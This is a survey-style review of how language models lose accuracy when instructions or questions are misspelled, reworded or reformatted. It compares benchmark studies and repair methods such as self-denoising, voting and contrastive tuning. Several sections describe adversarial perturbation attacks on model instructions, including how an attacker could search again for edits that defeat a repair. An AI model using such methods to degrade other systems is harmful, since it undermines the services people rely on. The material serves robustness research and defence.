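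Finding benchmark items in a model's training text does not show how much they raised its score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares several ways of matching text by estimating how much each kind of overlap raised a model's score. In 8 of 13 benchmarks, more than half of the items counted as contaminated for Meta's first LLaMA model. For some benchmarks, however, overlap brought no significant gain, and no single matching method worked best for every benchmark and model.

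If a model's training text is secret, researchers can look for signs of exposure in its output. *Time Travel in LLMs*, a 2023 study, gave GPT-4 the first sentence of an item from WNLI, one of the GLUE tasks. The request said the item came from the WNLI development set and asked for the second sentence, which GPT-4 reproduced exactly. When the request didn't name the dataset, GPT-4 wrote something else. The difference is strong evidence that GPT-4 had seen this item as part of WNLI, because naming the dataset wouldn't have made the second sentence easier to guess from the first.

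A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, or its developers may have trained it not to repeat long passages. This kind of test also gives little evidence of whether the model remembers the label.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces a method that tests whole datasets by adding other items from the same dataset to the prompt and measuring whether they make the model more confident. The added items usually raise confidence on an unfamiliar dataset, but raise it less, or even lower it, if the model has already trained on that dataset. The method also responds to training on related or altered data, so it is useful for finding broad familiarity, but a positive result doesn't prove that the model saw the test items themselves.

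Later training can hide evidence that a model was trained on test items. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a model on test items, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They measured how often a detector would rank an item from the training data above one the model had never seen, so 50% is chance. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning, one detector based on the model's outputs scored 52.9% and another, based on slightly altered items, scored 47.3%. A detector that compared the model with a reference model still scored 88.4% after 64 steps, but outsiders may not have a suitable reference model. The tests used mathematics and science problems, which are longer than most GLUE items.

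Developers can also train on test data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the training data for the model Soofi S included four evaluation sets. A program had selected data by looking for the label "train," and at least one benchmark, GPQA, had published its only set of questions under that label. The four also included BLiMP, which tests whether models prefer acceptable sentences to unacceptable ones, much as CoLA does. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and saw no sudden jump, but they stress that they never considered such tracking a safeguard against contamination.

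### What exposure does to a perturbation test

Suspected exposure is a good reason not to use GLUE to test a model on unfamiliar material, and Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided using it that way when they tested ChatGPT. But the argument by Yan and colleagues implies that a perturbation test on familiar material can still reveal a weakness. If a model has trained extensively on SST-2 and fails when "Determine" becomes "Qetermine," the cause can't be a lack of training on film reviews.

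A small loss in accuracy does not show that a model is robust to damaged instructions, because a model that has seen the test items may answer them correctly without using the instruction. Suppose a model has memorized the labels of 60% of the test items and gives those answers whatever the instruction says. On the other 40%, it is right 80% of the time with a clean instruction and 50% of the time with a damaged one. Its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, a PDR of 0.13. Without the memorized labels, its accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 50%, a PDR of 0.38, even though damaged instructions affect its use of the instruction equally in both cases.

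Training on the task can have the same effect even if the model has memorized no labels. Sun and colleagues' tests of wrong instructions suggest that a model may work out much of what to do from the input and the answer options. If a model hardly uses the instruction, perturbing it would do little to lower the score.

Memorization can also exaggerate the loss in accuracy when researchers change the test sentences. Suppose the same model recalls the labels of 60% of the original SST-2 sentences but can't recall them once the sentences are reworded. Its accuracy would fall from 92% to 80% even if it classified the reworded sentences as well as the originals it hadn't memorized. The PDR would again be 0.13, but this time the entire drop would come from losing memorized answers.

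## Which methods win back the lost accuracy?

Researchers have tried to recover lost accuracy by correcting a damaged instruction before the model uses it, by combining the answers to several versions of it, and by training models to depend less on wording. Agrawal and colleagues compared methods of all these types on CoLA, QNLI and SST-2. Asking a model to correct the instruction worked best and recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy.

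### Correcting the instruction first

Agrawal and colleagues call this method self-denoising, because the model that will do the task also cleans up its own instruction. For one of the damaged SST-2 instructions, the basic version works as follows:

1. DeepWordBug has turned the instruction into "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative'."
2. The researchers place it in a second prompt, which asks the model to restore a sentence that an attack may have altered. The model has to leave the words "positive" and "negative" alone and reply with nothing but the restored sentence.
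3. The same prompt contains three solved examples, each a damaged instruction for MNLI followed by its original.
4. If the correction succeeds, the model replies with "Evaluate" and "classify" in place of the two misspellings.
5. The researchers put the restored instruction in front of every film comment and score the answers as usual.

The model can make the request clear without recovering the exact original. TextFooler's version of the same instruction starts with "Estimating the emotion," and changing that to "Estimate the emotion" would be enough. Other damage is harder to undo because the replacement words have a different meaning. The solved examples help with this by showing how this kind of attack distorts words. In two of them, "sentences" has become "condemns," and in the third it has become "penalty."

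Correction takes little compute because the model does it once per instruction rather than once per comment. In the repeated version, the model keeps correcting its own output until the text stops changing, up to a maximum of five rounds.

For the third version, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model to do the correcting, using 2,882 pairs of damaged and original texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Of the pairs, 2,530 are altered test items from AdvGLUE, the other 352 are instructions for MRPC, and none come from CoLA, QNLI or SST-2.

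### Voting, alignment and smoothing

The voting method gives the model the same correction prompt five times, with a setting that makes its replies vary, to produce five versions of the instruction. The model then labels each comment once with each version, and the method keeps the majority label. For 1,800 comments, this takes 9,000 answers instead of 1,800.

Representation alignment changes the model itself. Each layer of a language model converts the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden representations, and passes them to the next layer. Agrawal and colleagues added LoRA parameters and trained them on the same 2,882 pairs to make the representation of a damaged text more like that of its original. In Llama 3, they compared the two representations at the 16th of 32 layers. If the representations match there, the later layers receive almost the same input whether or not the instruction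 was damaged.

Perplexity smoothing replaces unusual words in an instruction with more predictable ones. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a misspelling usually raises it. The method finds the ten words whose removal changes perplexity the most, ignoring label words and very common words. It then hides these words one at a time, has another language model suggest five replacements for each, and keeps the five versions of the instruction with the lowest perplexity before moving on. But a predictable word isn't necessarily the right one. In "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text," the word "quality" could fit as well as "sentiment," but it would change the task.

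### What each method recovered

The table shows the average PDR for each attack. The improvement is the percentage by which a method lowered the overall average PDR, and clean accuracy is the score with undamaged instructions.

| Method | PDR, TextFooler | PDR, DeepWordBug | Average PDR improvement | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.174 | 0.077 | – | 80.1% |
| Self-denoising, once | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% | 80.0% |
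| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% | 79.1% |
| Voting over five versions | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% | 79.8% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% | 79.3% |

Every method kept clean accuracy within about one point of the original. Perplexity smoothing made the damage worse for both attacks.

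The improvements look smaller when converted into accuracy. Damaged instructions lowered average accuracy from about 80% to 70%. Repeated self-denoising raised it to about 74.4%, and the fine-tuned version to about 75.1%. Those two results are less than a point apart, although their PDR improvements are 44.3% and 59.2%. Part of the reason is that the PDR compares each repaired system with its own accuracy on clean instructions, which fine-tuning lowered by a point. A method that makes a model slightly worse on clean instructions can therefore appear more robust than it is.

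Basic self-denoising removed about four-fifths of the loss from misspellings but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. This makes sense, since "clahsify" has only one plausible correction, while a wrong but correctly spelled word may not look like an error. Fine-tuning more than halved the loss from replaced words but left twice as much loss from misspellings as the untrained repeated version did. The training pairs may explain this. AdvGLUE was built without DeepWordBug, so examples of its misspellings could come only from the 352 MRPC instructions.

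Repeating the correction lowered the average PDR by only about 0.003, and on QNLI it raised the PDR from 0.085 to 0.091. The fine-tuned version helped most on SST-2, where the PDR fell from 0.134 to 0.036. On CoLA, representation alignment and all three forms of self-denoising gave almost the same result, with PDRs between 0.052 and 0.057.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gains

The fine-tuned version of self-denoising was trained on edits made by TextFooler and DeepWordBug, the same programs that damaged the test instructions, so its 59.2% improvement partly reflects training on the kinds of edits they make. Representation alignment has the same advantage. Basic self-denoising involved no such training, but its three solved examples show word replacements that look like TextFooler's.

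The instructions for different tasks are also alike. In PromptBench, those for CoLA and MNLI both use phrases such as "determine if" and "Respond with," followed by the permitted answers. A model that has seen undamaged instructions for one task therefore has a good guide to the original wording of another task's instructions. Instructions that a company wrote for its own use could be harder to restore.

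The correction prompt also listed the label words, which the attacks had left intact. Real typing errors can occur anywhere, including in a label such as "positive." A company could still give the model the correct labels, but the test doesn't show how well self-denoising would work if the model had only the damaged ones.

Results can also overstate how well self-denoising protects against an attacker who knows about it, if the damaging edits were found by testing an unprotected model. Suppose the search finds that "clahsify" lowers an unprotected model's accuracy by five points. If self-denoising corrects that word, the edit does no harm to the protected system. An attacker who searched again, measuring accuracy after the correction, would drop "clahsify" and look for edits that the model fails to correct.

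Agrawal and colleagues don't say in their paper whether they repeated the search for each repair. Their formula for PDR applies the perturbation and then the repair, which fits either procedure. The usage notes for their code mention "attack pipelines" but don't show which procedure they used either. This matters less for accidental errors, because nobody selects them to get past a repair.

The results come from only two models. With the fine-tuned version, Llama 3's PDR fell from 0.192 to 0.082 and Flan-T5's from 0.059 to 0.021. Self-denoising depends on how well a model can correct English, so a more capable model should do it better but may also need it less.

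### Contrastive instruction tuning

Other researchers have tried to make models robust during training, so that instructions don't need correcting later. Yan and colleagues developed contrastive instruction tuning, which teaches a model to represent two wordings of a request in nearly the same way. They paired each of about 52,000 training items with one that had the same input and answer but a differently worded instruction. They also matched each item with others that had the same instruction but a different input and answer.

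During training, the model's representation of an item should become more similar to that of its reworded partner and less similar to those of the other items. The contrastive loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

L(contrast) = −log [ exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) + Σ exp(s⁻ ÷ τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the item and its reworded partner, and each s⁻ is its similarity to one of the items with a different answer. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations, so it can't exceed 1. Setting the constant τ to 0.05 magnifies small differences in similarity. If s⁺ is 0.9 and the only item with a different answer has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is about 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to about 2.13.

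The model also has to keep giving the right answers, so the total loss adds this term to the usual one:

L(total) = L(answer) + w × L(contrast)

L(answer) is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer. Yan and colleagues set the weight w to L(answer) ÷ L(contrast), which makes the two terms equally large, and describe 1,000 as its upper limit. But their printed formula takes the larger of the ratio and 1,000, which would make 1,000 a lower limit. This is probably a misprint, but it matters to anyone reproducing the method.

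For a fair comparison, Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca on the same data with the ordinary loss alone. They tested the models on up to 300 items from each GLUE task, with six new instructions per task for each type of change. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Instructions | Alpaca | Ordinary further training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
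| Misspelled (DeepWordBug) | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Words replaced (TextFooler) | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Random string added (CheckList) | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Reworded by translation | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary training, although the averages in the table differ by 2.9. Some of the gain is a general improvement, since accuracy on clean instructions also rose by 1.9 points. The accuracy gap between clean instructions and those with replaced words shrank from 6.1 to 3.6 points.

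Most of Alpaca's improvement came from ordinary further training, which added about 17 points on clean instructions and 18 on those with replaced words. Much of this gain is probably due to training on the tasks themselves.

The gains on individual tasks need careful interpretation. Accuracy on CoLA rose from 62.0% to 68.4%, the largest improvement of any task type. But labeling every sentence acceptable would score about 70%, so the trained model may just have accepted sentences more consistently. On QNLI with replaced words, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 49.9%, which is still no better than guessing. The gain on SST-2 was 1.4 points, less than the margin of error of about 3.4 points for 300 items at 90% accuracy.

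### Matching the answers to different wordings

Sun and colleagues used a lighter form of training. In front of each instruction they placed a soft prompt, a series of numbers that the model processes as if they were words. They trained only the soft prompt and left the model itself unchanged.

GPT-4 wrote paraphrases of about 1,000 instructions for each model. For each paraphrase, training penalized both wrong answers and any difference between the model's output probabilities with the paraphrase and with the original. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

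The table shows accuracy in percent with instructions that the models hadn't seen in training.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Flan-T5-3B, BIG-bench Lite | 51.9 | 53.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, MMLU | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench Lite | 42.9 | 46.6 |

Accuracy with familiar instructions hardly changed. For Alpaca on BIG-bench Lite, the gap between familiar and new instructions fell from 4.7 points to 1.3.

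The benefit depended on combining the soft prompt with the penalty for different outputs. The soft prompt alone raised accuracy on new instructions by at most 0.3 points. When Sun and colleagues trained all of Flan-T5's parameters on the paraphrases, its accuracy on BIG-bench Lite dropped to 42.3%. Training a whole model on a small set of paraphrases can apparently do more harm than the wording problem it was meant to solve.

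### Training on damaged instructions

A simpler idea is to include errors in the training instructions. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined about 123,000 training items and damaged the instructions in six ways: deleting very common words, deleting random words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words and adding misspellings. They trained versions of four models with between 0% and 100% of the instructions damaged.

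The benchmarks included MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but not GLUE. The table shows accuracy in percent when all the test instructions were damaged.

| Model and benchmark | Before instruction tuning | Trained on clean instructions | Trained on damaged instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
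| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, BIG-Bench Hard | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIG-Bench Hard | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains from training on damaged instructions are under one point. The largest, 3.2 points for the smaller Qwen model on BIG-Bench Hard, recovered only part of the accuracy that the model had lost after tuning on clean instructions. All these test prompts contained solved examples, so there was probably less lost accuracy to recover.

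On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 80% to 13% when a quarter of the test instructions were damaged, but was about 45% when all of them were damaged. More damage shouldn't raise accuracy, so these scores probably reflect a problem with the test or the scoring and are weak evidence about the training method.

Training on damaged instructions did little harm, though. When Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with all the words shuffled, it scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard with clean test prompts, compared with 60.9% after normal training. Like Sun and colleagues' tests with wrong instructions, this result suggests that a model can infer much of the task from the input.

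### Do the special training methods beat varied wording?

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) retested contrastive instruction tuning alongside PPCL, a method that penalizes differences between the outputs for two wordings of a task. They compared both with simply training on many wordings of each task. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from task types not in the training data.

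The special methods mostly did no better than varied wording. The most reliable approach was to use only one wording in each batch, the group of examples a model processes before its parameters change. Sadrieh and Štefánik scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much the text overlapped with the correct answer. On the worst wording of each task, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.363 with this approach, up from 0.210 when trained on a single wording per dataset. Contrastive tuning came first on average for Qwen3 8B, but not for the other models.

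Mixing all the wordings of an example in one batch worked less well. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated the parameter changes that each wording would produce. For 57% to 64% of the parameters, these changes conflicted in direction, so they partly cancel out.

They also found a likely reason for the weak results of contrastive tuning. It separated items with different meanings very clearly when the model's input included the answer, but hardly at all when the input contained only the prompt. This may be because, in the training data, an item and its reworded partner always have the same answer, while the items it should differ from have other answers. A model can therefore reduce the contrastive loss by comparing the answers, without learning that two instructions mean the same thing.

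Yan and colleagues measured their gains on new instructions for tasks that the model had been trained on, while Sadrieh and Štefánik tested unfamiliar tasks, where such gains are harder to achieve, so the two results are compatible. Sadrieh and Štefánik also write the loss with a fixed weight of 1,000 on the contrastive term. If they trained with that weight, they gave the term much more influence than Yan and colleagues describe, so the retest may not be an exact reproduction.

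Even after the best training, the difference between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of performance, depending on the method.

### When only the formatting changes

An instruction's format can also change while its words stay intact. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied capitalization, spacing, punctuation and the labels of answer options, for example by changing "Question:" to "QUESTION-" or options A and B to 1 and 2. They compared five methods with ordinary prompts containing two solved examples, using eight models with up to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. They measured spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

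| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects a model's general preference for certain labels | Smaller spread on six of eight models, higher accuracy on all eight |
| Template ensembles | Average the label probabilities from several formats | Smaller spread on four models, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalizes answers that change when random words in the input change | Lowest average rank by Matthews correlation |
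| LoRA training on varied formats | Trains added parameters on many formats | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread on only one model |
| The same training with a consistency penalty | Also penalizes different outputs for different formats | Larger spread and lower accuracy than without the penalty |

Batch calibration is easy to apply because it needs no training. Suppose a format makes a model favor "positive" on SST-2. For one comment, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.4, while its typical probabilities over the whole batch are 0.7 and 0.25. Calibration compares each probability with the typical one for that label. Because 0.6 is lower than usual for "positive" and 0.4 is higher than usual for "negative," the answer becomes "negative." The actual method uses logarithms, subtracting each label's average log probability over the batch from its log probability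 for the comment.

Batch calibration assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the test data so that 90% of the items had the same label, the method dropped below ordinary prompts in the ranking. It should therefore suit SST-2 and QNLI better than CoLA, whose labels are less balanced. If a company's customer comments are nearly all positive, calibration could turn many correct answers into wrong ones.

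How the answer was obtained also affected the spread. All eight models were more stable when a program chose the label with the highest probability than when the model wrote its answer and the program looked for an exact match. For Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy was 66% with the first method and 55% with the second. Hua and colleagues found choosing by probability less stable, but they compared it with using a language model as judge, which, unlike exact matching, can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form.

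Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. Batch calibration requires access to a model's probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide, so they used a majority vote over several formats. These are the average results:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Spread, ordinary prompt | Accuracy with voting | Spread with voting |
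|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 62.5% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 74.2% | 2.8 points |

The larger models were much more stable, but on some individual tasks the spread still reached eight to ten points. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases.

Voting probably worked better than averaging because one bad format can distort an average. If four formats give "positive" a probability of 0.45 and a fifth gives it 0.99, the average is 0.56 and the answer is "positive," but a vote goes four to one for "negative."

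The GLUE results agree most clearly with the other findings on voting. Voting lowered the average PDR by a third in Agrawal and colleagues' tests and lowered the spread by about 40% on the two large models. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed in either case. The studies agree less about training a model to treat different versions of a prompt alike. Representation alignment did about as well as voting on damaged GLUE instructions, but the consistency penalty made models less stable when the formatting changed.

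The rest of the two rankings can't be compared, because neither study tested the other's best method. Self-denoising might not help much with formatting, since "QUESTION-" contains no misspelled or misleading word to correct. Batch calibration could help with a damaged instruction that pushes a model toward one label, but it can't restore task information that the instruction has lost.

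## Do the findings hold for newer models and harder tasks?

The newest model in the GLUE instruction tests was Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and the leading models are now several generations ahead of it. Results from other benchmarks suggest that the best models lose much less accuracy than those earlier models did when the wording changes. But even strong models answer some questions correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

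### Fifteen ways to alter a question

*Brittlebench*, which a team at Meta updated in October 2026, alters existing benchmarks in ways that should not change the right answers. Six of its eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The other two are GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short computer programs. Most of the changes are to the question itself, so they are closer to AdvGLUE's altered film comments than to altered instructions.

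For each group of changes, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on the multiple-choice tests from the most damaging change. The prompts contained no solved examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Typing errors, missing common words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
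| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording by GPT-4o | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Average of the four groups | | 2.58 | 5.13 | 4.23 | 11.45 |
| Clean accuracy | | 78.6% | 74.0% | 66.4% | 43.5% |

Dividing each model's loss by its clean accuracy converts the loss to a PDR. Claude's loss of 2.58 points corresponds to a PDR of about 0.03, GPT-5's to 0.07 and Llama 3.1 8B's to 0.26.

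The averages in the table are also higher than the typical loss, because each one combines four worst results. Over all 15 changes, the mean loss is about 1.5 points for Claude, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's high average in the table comes largely from two changes, quotation marks around the text and an added persona.

Some of Llama's loss is probably due to answer formatting. The scoring program counted an answer only if the model put the option letter inside an answer tag. In prompts with solved examples and added quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options.

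A persona, an emotional phrase, merged words and extra spaces around punctuation each lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 4.1 points, while padding barely lowered it. Such similar losses from such different changes are surprising, so part of the loss may have a common cause, such as a difference in how the team set up those runs.

The typing errors were also much denser than in ordinary writing. In the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting one. Claude lost 4.3 points on text with this many errors, so its loss from a single error should be far smaller. A language model that checked 2,400 of the altered questions found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time.

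A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5. Some of the changes in ranking were probably minor, since swapping two neighboring models counts as a change but still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Without solved examples, the average correlation between the clean and altered rankings ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation.

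Word-level changes lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy on the HumanEval programming test from 37.2% to 0.9%. Accuracy fell because the model copied the damage into its programs, a kind of failure that can't occur in a one-word answer. For example, it wrote "numbe r" where the program needed "number," so code with sound logic would not run.

On GSM8K, padding reduced the same model's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added text raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. The clean scores are suspiciously low, since Alajrami and colleagues measured about 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B, an older and much smaller model. Problems with the prompt or the scoring may explain part of these changes.

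### Separating difficulty from wording

A model's answers can vary because some questions are harder than others or because the wording affects the answer. *Brittlebench* separates the two by comparing a model's results on the same questions in different wordings. Here is a small invented example:

| Question | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
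| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a set of answers is p × (1 − p), where p is the share that are right. Half of all the answers in the table are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It has two parts:

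total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance within questions is 0 for questions 1 and 4 and 0.25 for questions 2 and 3, so it averages 0.125. The variance between questions, calculated from the four shares (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0), is also 0.125. The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance, here 0.5. Accuracy is 50% in every column, so the PDR would be zero for every change.

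Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. The team ran each version of a question only once, so some of the variation may be random. They therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

The brittleness score is a share of the variance, so a very accurate model can have a high score. Suppose a model always answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other four right in half of the wordings. It is wrong only 2% of the time, but its brittleness score is 0.51, about the same as in the table.

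A model that guessed at random each time a question was reworded would score close to 1, since no question would be consistently easier for it than the others. This matters for harder tasks such as MMLU and GPQA, where wording accounted for more than half of the variance. The team attributes this to models now having similar knowledge of these subjects, so that they differ mainly in their robustness to wording. For GPQA, an equally plausible explanation is that models have low confidence in many answers, so a small change in wording is enough to change their answers.

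The human grading in Hua and colleagues' study fits the second explanation. Gemma 2 was either right in all 12 wordings or wrong in all 12 on 86% of ARC questions, but on only 52% of GPQA questions. Each figure comes from just 50 questions, but together they suggest that results on easy tasks such as SST-2 could underestimate how often wording matters when a model is near the limit of its knowledge.

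### The effect of size and reasoning

Larger models in *Brittlebench* were somewhat less sensitive to damaged words, but not reliably less sensitive to other changes. With the worst word-level change, the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost 9.3 points, the one with 8 billion lost 8.5 and the one with 32 billion lost 7.5. The 8-billion model had the largest average loss of the three because it lost 16.5 points from quotation marks.

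The team also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 became more robust when it reasoned step by step before answering. They used the three word-level changes that did the most damage.

| | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points. It also reduced errors on clean questions, and the altered questions raised the error rate by about a third both with and without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to help mostly by making Claude more accurate in general.

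In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's scores by an average of 5.1 points. The reasoning comparison left out questions where the scoring program could not find an answer in the reply, which may account for part of the difference. It also gave each question equal weight, so larger benchmarks had more influence.

### Being right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested newer models on questions that most people find easy. They wrote 136 families of four similar prompts, 544 in all. Some are text puzzles, and others ask about an image, such as how many of its coffee mugs have no steam rising from them.

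They ran each prompt six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from those six would all be right. If five of the six are right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong one, so the prompt's score is one-third. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
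| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Any model that makes errors will score lower on the stricter test. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts, which it got wrong on nearly every run.

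The difference between the columns reflects more than sensitivity to wording. The prompts in a family can have different right answers, some versions change the layout of an image, and one version may be harder than the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which can't happen on GLUE. The nine highest-ranked models got all 16 right 83% to 97% of the time on the text-only families, and 64% to 89% of the time on those with images. Reasoning effort also mattered much more for text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its score on the stricter test rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual tasks. The gain for mathematics and rule-following is much larger than the one Claude Opus 4.5 got from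 reasoning in Meta's test, though the two tests use different kinds of questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't estimate reliability on everyday questions. This selection is less unfair to the newest models than AdvGLUE's was to BERT, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row.

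### Average and worst wordings

A model's score on one wording of a request can be anywhere between its best and its worst. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured this range on open-ended requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and the researchers corrected them by hand. GPT-4 Turbo estimated the chance that a model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own.

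Llama 2 70B had an average win rate of 29.2% across the 11 wordings. The rate was 9.4% when only its worst result for each request counted, and 54.9% when only its best counted.

No single wording would produce either extreme, because the worst wording differs from one request to the next. The same distinction applies to SST-2. Suppose two instructions each give 90% accuracy on 100 comments, but they have no mistakes in common. The average accuracy and the worst instruction's accuracy are both 90%, but only 80% of the comments are classified correctly under both instructions.

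Chance also widens the range between the worst and best scores. If a model won 30% of comparisons at random and wording had no effect, then in 11 comparisons it would almost certainly lose at least one and would have a 98% chance of winning at least one, so its worst score would be near 0 and its best near 98%. Part of the range for Llama 2 may therefore come from ordinary variation between answers.

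Larger models weren't more consistent across wordings in this test. The standard deviation between wordings was 13.3 points for Llama 2 7B, 16.3 for 13B and 15.6 for 70B. However, the smallest model won so rarely that its scores had less room to vary. The three models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests, so each model would need its own list of wordings to avoid.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that researchers should test many instructions and summarize the results in the way that fits their purpose. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million answers in their main experiments. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases, they found a pair of valid instructions that ranked the models in largely opposite orders. However, they scored each instruction on only 100 items, and picking the most extreme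 pair exaggerates chance differences.

For a company that will run one fixed instruction on customer comments, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their best instruction, then checking that instruction on new items. For a developer describing a model's general ability, they recommend the average. They also propose a combined score for products in which users write their own prompts:

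combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged 0.17 across instructions, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.60 with every instruction would have a combined score of 0.60. Falcon would be the better choice for the company with one fixed instruction, and the other model for the public product.

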